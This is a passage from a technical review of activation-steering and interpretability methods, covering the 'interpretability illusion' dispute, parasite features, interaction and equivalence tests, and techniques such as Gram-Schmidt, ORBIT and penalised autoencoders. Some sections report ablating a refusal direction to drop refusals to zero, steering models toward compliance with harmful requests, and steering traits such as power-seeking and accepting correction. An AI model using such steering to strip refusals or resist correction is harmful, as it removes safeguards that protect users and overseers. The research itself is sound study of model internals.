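The interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 2 + 1 = 0. The two directions are orthogonal, each has a large effect, and the effects add exactly, so the test classifies the pair as two functionally independent mechanisms. But only the third unit carries the signal, and neither direction includes that unit. The last row shows the problem, because removing the whole plane containing a and b leaves the output unchanged.

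Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, on the name task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes the order of the names, first in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and then in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP in the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's margin. A reduction above 100 per cent means the margin reversed on average.

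| What the swap replaces | Fall in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

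The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so changes along at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect the MLP's output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. Swapping all the hidden units slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

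The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that the stream is less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers write at a token passes through it. They also found no direction there that all later components ignore. This gives some reassurance about steering directions, which are usually in the stream.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

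Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that ordinary activations vary partly along dimensions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will usually have a component along those dimensions.

The proof offered is the check's result on the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check appears to reject a good direction.

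That result comes from a vector of the wrong length. The swap formula needs a unit vector, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length one gives the full 5 and closes the gap, although a footnote in the reply predicts that the gap would widen. The check can't reject any direction that affects the output, including the misleading direction a, because this network's output depends on the activations along only one line. The toy network therefore doesn't show whether the check would reject good directions in a real model.

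Wu and colleagues also describe the network as computing x − x + x, where the component along a contributes x, the component along b contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. On this view, the path through a is real, but the path through b normally cancels it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer can give a the role of the third unit. But they note that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a cancelling pair.

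The GPT-2 evidence is disputed too. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2 per cent of answers, compared with about 85 per cent in their own work on another model. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that single components rarely decide an answer, and that three components with this effect would reliably change it. A 46.7 per cent fall in the margin seems too large to dismiss.

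The two camps have since moved closer, at least in authorship, because Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also listed as an author of the 2024 conference version of the original. *Parasite Features* takes a middle position. It argues that an intervention that joins two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful to the model, but it doesn't treat the use of ignored dimensions as a fault in itself.

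Swapping along direction a changes the output, but it remains an open question whether a path that always cancels on ordinary inputs is part of the model's mechanism. A successful intervention along one direction is not enough to show that it is. Swapping or removing the whole component is an easy further check.

### Parasite features

In the copying network, the second unit is inactive on every ordinary input. *Parasite Features* shows that a similar problem can arise when both directions are active on ordinary text. The problem requires one direction, d, that separates inputs by some feature, and another, s, that changes the output, but the model does not have to connect the two.

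Take a model that writes correct English. After "The woman next to the counter", it predicts "is", as it does for a man. Suppose d separates sentences about women from sentences about men, s controls whether the verb is plural, and the two are orthogonal. Consider this swap between a sentence with activation x and another with activation x*:

x′ = x + (d·(x* − x))(d + λs)

The formula takes the difference in gender along d and adds it along both d and s, with λ setting the strength along s. Suppose men lie near −2 along d and women near +2. Every sentence starts at −3 along s, and the verb becomes plural above +1. With λ = 2, swapping from a woman into a man adds about 8 along s, so the sentence moves to about +5 and the verb becomes plural. Swapping between two women who differ by 0.1 along d adds only 0.2, and the verb stays singular. The experiment would suggest that the model uses gender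 to choose verb number, although the link comes only from the formula.

The paper proves that such a swap always exists if the two groups are far enough apart along d, relative to the spread within each group. Ordinary swaps cannot amplify the difference because they read and write along the same unit vector. A second theorem covers ordinary swaps, but it requires a much wider separation between the groups.

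The experiments train both kinds of swap in the residual stream. The more flexible kind rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this swap made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Qwen2-1.5B, the largest effect was 2.83 in log-odds with the flexible swap and 2.03 with rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, it was 2.46 and 2.53, so the effect didn't require the extra flexibility.

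Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is a more worrying case. It had been hard to isolate whether a two-digit sum carries a one using methods that rely only on rotations. The flexible swap succeeded at layer 20, where swapping the carry changed the answer by 10, as a real carry would. But the same training could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent. No sensible method of addition changes a sum by 7 because of a carry. The training must therefore be able to create the link between the carry and the answer, so success with 10 is not good evidence that the model represents the carry this way.

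The paper also reports that the direction separating the inputs was orthogonal to the one changing the outputs, while for genuine verb agreement the two could be aligned. This is weaker evidence than the test with other numbers, since orthogonal directions can still be causally connected. In a third check, ablating the two-dimensional subspace used for the swap lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while ablating random planes gave 99.12 per cent, plus or minus 0.13. The paper concludes that addition doesn't need the subspace, but 98.8 per cent is about two and a half times that spread below the random average. The paper adds that later layers might have compensated for a larger loss.

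To say when two directions really are unrelated, *Parasite Features* offers two conditions:

- Data-level independence requires the directions to concern conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. A competent model should then process them separately.
- Subspace-level independence is the condition met earlier, that moving along d does not shift the decision boundary that s sets.

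The condition on the data is easier to check, but it depends on the model being competent. Sentiment and harmfulness are distinct concepts, yet steering towards positive sentiment reduces refusals. Checking the condition on the subspaces requires an experiment like the four runs, which has the same weaknesses.

These results matter most for directions found by searching for a causal effect, such as the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent. A useful control is to run the same search for a link that nobody believes the model contains. If that search succeeds as easily, the first search's success is only weak evidence for the original link.

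### Interactions that a test can miss

A causal test can miss a real interaction, most often because the doses are too small. Cutting both doses to a quarter can reduce a contrast from 0.8 to about 0.05. Whether a dose is too small depends on the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues removed Gemma's code-block markers completely with a dose of 3.5, only 0.6 per cent of the activation's length. With a direction for cautious answers, it took a dose of 15 to cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. It is therefore safer to choose each dose by its effect on its own target than by its size.

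Self-repair can also hide dependence. If r and v back each other up, ablating both exposes the dependence unless a third component replaces them. If one does, the output is the same in all four runs and the contrast is zero. Holding later components at their normal values while ablating r and v can reveal this.

Averaging over prompts can also hide an interaction, as when a contrast of +0.6 on one prompt cancels a contrast of −0.6 on another. Reading log-odds directly from the model, instead of sampling text, leaves almost no measurement noise on a single prompt. The variation between prompts is then real, and the mean absolute contrast, 0.6 here, will show it. That figure can be compared with a baseline from pairs of random directions.

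Some measures cannot detect a small change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The refusal rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, while a linear probe for moral content still scored 100 per cent. The study reports that moral comprehension remained intact.

The probe was very unlikely to show any other result, because it had scored 100 per cent at all 25 stages of training that the study examined, even though fine-tuning rotated the model's moral subspace by about 40 degrees. Suppose a probe's readings for two groups are 10 standard deviations apart, with its threshold midway between them. If an ablation cut that gap by 40 per cent, to 6 standard deviations, the probe would misclassify only about 1 reading in 740. On 200 test items, it would still score 100 per cent about three times out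 of four.

Two of the study's other measures support its conclusion better than the probe does, because they could have shown a change. The model's moral judgment score differed by only 0.02 between the two conditions (0.73 and 0.75). The moral direction's cosine similarity with its counterpart in the base model was 0.749 after the ablation, close to the 0.757 reported for the fine-tuned model.

A positive control tests whether a measure can detect an effect that is known to be present. Reblitz-Richardson used one to test a measure of how much of a direction's length lies within the moral subspace. At the last token before OLMo's answer, even known moral directions had only 0.40 to 0.47 of their length there, while 5 per cent of matched random directions exceeded 0.557. The activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so a three-dimensional subspace captures about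 √(3/15), or 0.45, of a random vector's length. Any direction would have looked unrelated to morality by this standard, so Reblitz-Richardson rightly rules out the measure at that token.

### How small is small enough?

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the directions for refusal and moral judgment in Qwen 2.5 7B and found a cosine similarity of 0.32. This was below the study's threshold for detecting a coupling, about 0.47, so Reblitz-Richardson treats the two as separate but calls the margin thin. Stating the threshold is good practice because it lets readers see how large a coupling the study could have missed. However, a result below the threshold doesn't establish that the directions are independent, and a noisier experiment is more likely to miss a real coupling.

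In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the interaction is too large to ignore. Before the experiment, we choose a bound, the largest interaction we would regard as negligible. We then compute a confidence interval for the contrast and claim independence only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the bound. A 90 per cent interval corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of wrongly claiming independence, because the procedure is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level.

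Suppose each direction alone changes the log-odds of a refusal by 2, and we set the bound at 0.2, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 55. The average contrast turns out to be 0.05, and the contrasts have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. What we can conclude depends on the number of prompts:

| Prompts | 90% interval for the contrast | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.19 to 0.29 | No interaction detected, but equivalence not shown |
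| 400 | −0.03 to 0.13 | Equivalence shown |
| 2,500 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Interaction detected, and small enough to neglect |

With 50 prompts, an ordinary significance test would not detect an interaction, but this doesn't establish independence because the interval still allows an interaction larger than the bound. With 2,500 prompts, the interaction is distinguishable from zero, yet practical independence is better supported than it was with 50.

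The bound has to be small relative to the separate effects of the interventions. If each direction alone changed the log-odds by only 0.04, almost any experiment would give an interval inside ±0.2, so the result would not be evidence of independence. Setting the bound at a tenth of the smaller separate effect avoids this, though the fraction is a matter of judgment.

Equivalence on average also doesn't show that the contrast is small on individual prompts. If the contrasts in this example follow a normal distribution, about five prompts in six have a contrast larger than 0.2 in absolute value. A claim about individual prompts needs its own bound, for instance that no more than 5 per cent of them have a contrast larger than 0.5.

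The same method would make representational independence testable. Its definition requires exactly equal expression at every layer, which no measurement can confirm. We could instead require the cross-effect to lie within a bound at each layer. Testing 20 layers this way needs no correction for multiple tests, because we would claim independence only if every layer passed.

### Where a result stops applying

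Even a well-run equivalence test covers only the conditions tested. Late in a network, two directions may appear independent because too few layers remain for either to have much effect. For this reason, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, left layer 29 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B out of their steering experiments after early trials there had little effect on the text.

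A causal test can also give the wrong answer if it steers at the wrong token positions. Danilov and colleagues found features at layer 9 that make a model playing a character step out of the role and speak as an assistant. Most of these still worked after the character had begun speaking, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. An experimenter who steered only the model's own replies would have concluded that the features had no such effect.

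Different interventions on the same information can also give different results. Adding the direction for cautious answers made Gemma invent less. But when Galeone and colleagues amplified, by up to 50 times, a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to unfamiliar names, refusals did not change. Switching off the 500 neurons in one layer that best separated invented entities from real ones had no effect either. A test of independence based on either of those last two interventions would have found no effect for a second intervention to interact with.

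A result from one model may not hold in another. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal responded to a single harm direction and that about three quarters of its causal input came from outside the moral subspace. The same kind of test in Llama 3.1 8B suggested that refusal draws more broadly on moral content in that model.

Changing the dose can change even the sign of an interaction. When two doses are applied along the direction that removes Gemma's code-block markers, the contrast is 0 at a dose of 1 each, because the markers appear in all four runs. At 2 each, only the combined dose passes the threshold for removing the markers, so the contrast is −1. At 4 each, either dose alone is enough, so the contrast is +1.

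## Can directions be made to act separately?

Two steering directions can affect each other because they overlap at the layer where we steer, because steering along one changes the length of the activation, or because later layers connect them. Overlap is the easiest of these to remove, and most published methods concentrate on it.

### Subtracting the shared part

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (*ORBIT*, 2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.46 between directions for a casual and an empathetic tone in Llama 3.2 3B. If r is the casual direction and v is the empathetic direction, each of length one, we can choose axes so that r = (1, 0) and v = (0.46, 0.89). Adding 10v to an activation then raises its dot product with r by 4.6.

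Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation keeps r and subtracts from v its component along r:

w = (v − 0.46r)/0.89 = (0, 1)

Adding 10w leaves the dot product with r unchanged, but w is 27 degrees away from v and may no longer represent the same thing. Suppose r and v each raise some score for empathy by 1 per unit. Then w raises it by only (1 − 0.46)/0.89 = 0.61 per unit. Whether this loss matters depends on why r and v overlap. The shared part may be an accident of the example prompts or part of what makes an answer empathetic, and the 63-degree angle between r and v is compatible with both.

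The order also matters, because starting from v changes the casual direction instead. Turning each vector outwards by 14 degrees splits the change evenly and leaves each with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to its original.

None of this changes how later layers process the activation. Suppose the next layer adds 0.3 times the activation's second coordinate to the component along r. Adding 10v then raises the r-component by 4.6 immediately and by 2.7 more at the next layer. Adding 10w leaves it unchanged at first but raises it by 3 at the next layer.

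### Changing the coordinates

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) keeps both vectors and changes how the activation is measured. We can write the part of x in the plane of r and v as z₁r + z₂v, with coordinates z₁ and z₂. In these coordinates, r is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), so they are orthogonal by construction.

This makes no difference for activation addition. Raising z₂ by 10 gives the same activation as adding 10v, so its dot product with r still rises by 4.6.

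The new coordinates matter when we set the amount of a trait to a chosen level instead of adding to it. Suppose x starts with no component in the plane, and we want a dot product of 5 with r and 0 with v. If we set r first, adding 5r raises the dot product with v to 2.3, and resetting that to 0 lowers the dot product with r to 3.9. If we set v first, its dot product is already 0, but adding 5r then raises it to 2.3. In the new coordinates, setting z₁ = 5 and z₂ = 0 gives 5r in either order. The dot product with v is still 2.3 because r and v overlap, but the amount of v is now measured by z₂, which is 0.

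For k directions in a model with d dimensions, the full method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. Find k orthonormal vectors that span the same space as the directions.
2. Split each activation into the part inside that space and a remainder.
3. Solve for the coordinates of the inside part along the original directions.
4. Rescale each coordinate so that the average positive example of its trait is at +1 and the average negative example is at −1.
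5. Set each coordinate to the desired level.
6. Convert back and add the remainder, which has not changed.

The method also finds the range over which each vector steers the model steadily, and makes −1 and +1 the ends of that range.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method on traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. In each multiple-choice question, one answer matched the trait, and the score was that answer's logit minus the other's. They varied the steering of a second trait and measured the standard deviation of the first trait's score. The table gives averages for Llama 2 7B over ten pairings with cosine similarities between 0.62 and 0.87.

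| Method | Spread in the measured trait's score |
|---|---|
| Add both vectors | 1.51 |
| Set the measured trait, then the other | 0.98 |
| Set the other trait, then the measured one | 0.36 |
| Set both in the new coordinates | 0.83 |

The new coordinates remove the dependence on order and cut the spread by 45 per cent compared with addition. But setting two traits in sequence gives an average spread of 0.67 across the two, which is lower than the 0.83 for the new coordinates. On this measure, the new coordinates divide the interference between the two traits without reducing it.

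The spread measures a cross-effect on the output, and it would be above zero even if the two effects added exactly. For addition, the grid of runs used to calculate the spread includes the four conditions needed for an interaction contrast, but Ogasawara and colleagues do not report that contrast.

They also measured how far the first trait's score could move while the second was held at −1 or +1. Addition gave ranges of 1.55 and 1.79, setting in sequence gave 3.22 and 3.04, and the new coordinates gave 3.22 and 3.51. Nearly all the gain over addition therefore came from setting levels. But when GPT-5-mini rated generated text from 0 to 10, setting in sequence gave ranges of only 0.09 and 0.16, while addition gave 1.95 and 2.79 and the new coordinates gave 2.24 and 3.29. The paper does not explain the difference. On Qwen 3 8B, with scores again based on logits, the new coordinates gave a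 wider range than addition when the second trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) and a narrower one when it was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62).

The hardest case was making a model less sycophantic but still warm. Unsteered, Llama 2 preferred the warm answer 61.5 per cent of the time. Steering against sycophancy cut this to 26.5 per cent. Adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30 per cent, while setting both levels in the new coordinates raised it to 43 per cent. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the remaining loss partly to examples that show both traits. Connections in later layers could also cause this loss, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

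They also report 42 per cent for addition in the new coordinates, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary addition. Their formulas imply that both methods should give the same activations, so the improvement must come from some other difference between the runs, perhaps the step sizes.

### Rotating without changing the length

Adding a large vector lengthens the stream, and the next normalisation then weakens everything else in it. ORBIT, from June 2026, avoids this by rotating activations:

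1. For each trait, take the difference-in-means direction and a second axis along which the pairs of examples vary most.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for the space that all these axes span.
3. At each new token, take the activation's dot product with each trait direction. Give the trait a weight of zero if the result is positive, and otherwise a weight equal to its size.
4. Add up the trait directions with these weights, and rescale the sum to length one to get a target.
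5. Replace the part of the activation inside the space with a vector of the same length along the target, and leave the rest alone.

For two orthogonal trait directions, an inside part of (−3, −4) becomes (3, 4), and its length stays at 5. If only one trait needs correcting, the method rotates within that trait's plane. The weight then cancels in step 4, so a dot product of −0.01 causes as complete a rotation as one of −10.

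ORBIT (Orthogonal Rotation-Based Intervention Technique) uses an orthogonal basis for the shared space, but it does not make the trait directions themselves orthogonal. Its target is a sum of the original directions. If the target is the empathetic direction, the rotated part still has 0.46 of its length along the casual direction.

ORBIT rotates the normalised input to every attention layer and MLP. This keeps the length of each input fixed, but the outputs of those layers can still change the length of the residual stream. Rotation alone steers weakly when little of an activation lies in the shared space, so Ghasemi and colleagues add an optional boost along the trait planes. The boost improved the scores, but it does not preserve length exactly.

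They compared ORBIT with adding difference-in-means vectors and with K-Steering, which follows the gradients of a trained classifier. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for every target. These are the average scores for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Targets steered together | Unsteered | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
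| Two personality traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Three personality traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |

The gains are large for personality traits, which include deception and humour, and small for tones. In the other two models, added vectors did slightly better than ORBIT on three tones. ORBIT's answers were a little more coherent, scoring 88 to 90 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for added vectors.

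Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that rotation works better because it can act at every layer, whereas repeated addition makes the text incoherent and so has to be limited to a few layers. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of preserving vector length.

It also tests whether several traits rise together, not whether they act separately. A casual direction that also made answers more empathetic would score well when both tones are targets. Raising one trait while suppressing another would test separation better, but Ghasemi and colleagues say they have shown suppression only in a limited setting.

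### Training features to overlap less

Miller and colleagues train thousands of directions at once to reduce the overlap among them. They start with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Its encoder takes an activation of 2,304 numbers, computes a strength for each of 65,536 features, keeps the 20 largest, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, and adds the results to reconstruct the activation.

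Training normally minimises the reconstruction error. Miller and colleagues add a penalty:

λ × the sum of (fⱼ·fₖ)² over all pairs of different features

To save computation, each training step applies the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features. The next stage freezes the feature directions, inserts the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tunes the language model around it on mathematics problems. Everything passing from layer 13 to layer 14 goes through the autoencoder, so the model must learn to work with features that overlap less.

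Their theorem on idealised linear read-outs gives the reason for the penalty. Let Z be the list of feature strengths, d the number of features, and G the matrix of dot products between features. Let A be the matrix that turns strengths into output scores, and ‖A‖ the most it can stretch a vector. If we raise one feature's strength by δ, the expected squared error in the output probabilities, averaged over the choice of feature, is at most

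½‖A‖² × [average of |(G − I)Z|² + δ²(d − 1)μ]

where μ is the average squared dot product between two different features. The theorem assumes a single linear read-out, whereas in the experiment the features feed into 13 more nonlinear layers.

The penalty can lower the bound only so far, because a result by Welch, cited by Miller and colleagues, limits how close to orthogonal a set of vectors can be. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, (d − 1)μ must be at least 27.4. Random directions would give about 28.4, so even a perfect penalty could make the features overlap only slightly less than random directions do. The real autoencoder keeps only 20 strengths, which discards most of the small readings that this overlap creates, so the theorem is at best a rough guide to that autoencoder.

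The main test swapped first names. Miller and colleagues found 12 features for conventionally male names and chose 30 problems about male characters from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They put each of the 12 names into each problem and swapped it for each of the other 11, which gave 3,960 combinations of old name, new name and problem. Whenever the old name's feature was active, they switched it off and set the new name's feature to a strength of 200.

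With the strictest penalty, the correct new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the answers, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases, and accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. Two other measures compared each answer with the model's answer before the swap:

| Penalty λ | Share of the original answer's tokens kept in order | Difference in the features used |
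|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Less interference should raise the first measure and lower the second. Both measures got worse at the two milder settings and improved slightly at the strictest one. They come closer to showing what else the intervention changed, while the appearance of the new name mainly shows that the intervention reached its target. The evidence for better isolation is therefore weaker than the rise of 12.7 percentage points suggests.

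Preserving the right answer is not a demanding test here either, because a person's name does not affect the arithmetic, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. They trained one autoencoder for each penalty, so the confidence intervals cover variation between examples but not between training runs.

In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often. For animal swaps in Gemma, the gain in correct names was smaller, from 90.6 to 93.4 per cent, but accuracy on the problems rose from 62.8 to 72.5 per cent. The Gemma autoencoder also used about a third fewer features under the strictest penalty.

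### Is orthogonality a useful guide?

Orthogonality might predict which vectors combine well, even if it doesn't guarantee independence. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026), using vectors for the language of an answer, its conciseness, and compliance with harmful requests. They added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each joint score was a harmonic mean of success on every target and the answer's relevance, so failure on one target lowered the score sharply.

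All three pairs of vectors were close to orthogonal at every depth, though language and conciseness had a slight positive cosine similarity in later layers. Steering for language and compliance together worked better on average than written instructions in all four models. Steering for language and conciseness together generally did worse than instructions, and its results varied more between languages. Kang and colleagues conjecture that the slight similarity explains the difference and that cosine similarity may predict which vectors can be combined.

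A simpler explanation is that instructions are a weak baseline whenever compliance is one of the targets, because models often refuse harmful requests even when instructed not to. Steering all three attributes together also beat instructions in every model, even though the three included the pair that had done worse. Comparing joint steering with each vector's effect alone would be a better test of interference. The overlap is also larger for languages that need more tokens, so Kang and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect text length.

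Ogasawara and colleagues' data cover a wider range of angles. The table shows how much the wealth-seeking score varied as they changed the steering of each of the other traits.

| Other trait | Cosine similarity with wealth-seeking | Spread when adding vectors | Spread when setting levels in the new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
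| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Traits with more overlap interfere more, so the angle is a somewhat useful guide. But when the vectors are added, the nearly orthogonal pair still has almost three quarters of the spread of the most overlapping pair. The new coordinates reduce its spread by 61 per cent, although it had hardly any overlap to remove. That reduction must come from setting levels, and setting them in sequence without the new coordinates gave almost the same figures (0.23 and 0.21, depending on the order). Four pairings are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the other traits' vectors may differ in strength.

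### Training for independence itself

The remaining option is to search for directions that don't change each other's expression in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with the representational-independence loss. The example with r and v shows why this requires more than orthogonalising. The next layer adds 0.3 times the second coordinate to the r-component, so a vector must be orthogonal to (1, 0.3) to leave the later r-component unchanged. Within the plane, that means steering along (−0.29, 0.96), which is 107 degrees from r. Adding 10 times this vector lowers the r-component by 2.9, and the next layer adds the 2.9 back.

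If we want no change at either layer, the vector must be orthogonal to both (1, 0) and (1, 0.3). These span the plane, so removing both components from v leaves zero. We then have to find a vector outside the plane that still makes answers empathetic, and there may not be a strong one. This plausibly explains why Wollschläger and colleagues' first independent direction affected refusal much less than a direction found without the constraint.

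Each further pairing of a layer with a prompt adds a constraint of this kind. A hundred prompts and 23 layers would give up to 2,300 constraints, nearly as many as the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Many of these constraints will be similar, but exact independence on every prompt may still be impossible. A search can only make the cross-effects small.

The search can reduce coupling through later layers, which orthogonalising does not remove. However, the loss measures only how ablating one direction changes the expression of another, so the directions may still interact in their effects on the output.

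The methods also differ greatly in what they require:

| Method | Preparation | Extra work while steering | Main limit on generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-Schmidt | A few vector operations | None | Removes overlap at one layer |
| New coordinates | One small matrix to factorise | About 25,000 multiplications per activation, for two directions in 4,096 dimensions | Tested mainly on multiple-choice questions |
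| ORBIT | Paired examples, and one number to calibrate for the boost | Projections at two points in every layer | Tested mainly on raising traits together |
| Penalised autoencoder | About 96 GPU-hours | Runs the autoencoder on every token | Requires a fine-tuned model, here one for mathematics |
| Independence loss | Gradient descent through the model for each direction | None beyond ordinary steering | Holds for the prompts, layers and ablations used in training |

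Gram-Schmidt, the new coordinates and ORBIT need little more than another set of examples for each added direction. With the independence loss, the number of pairs to train grows faster than the number of directions, reaching 15 for five directions.
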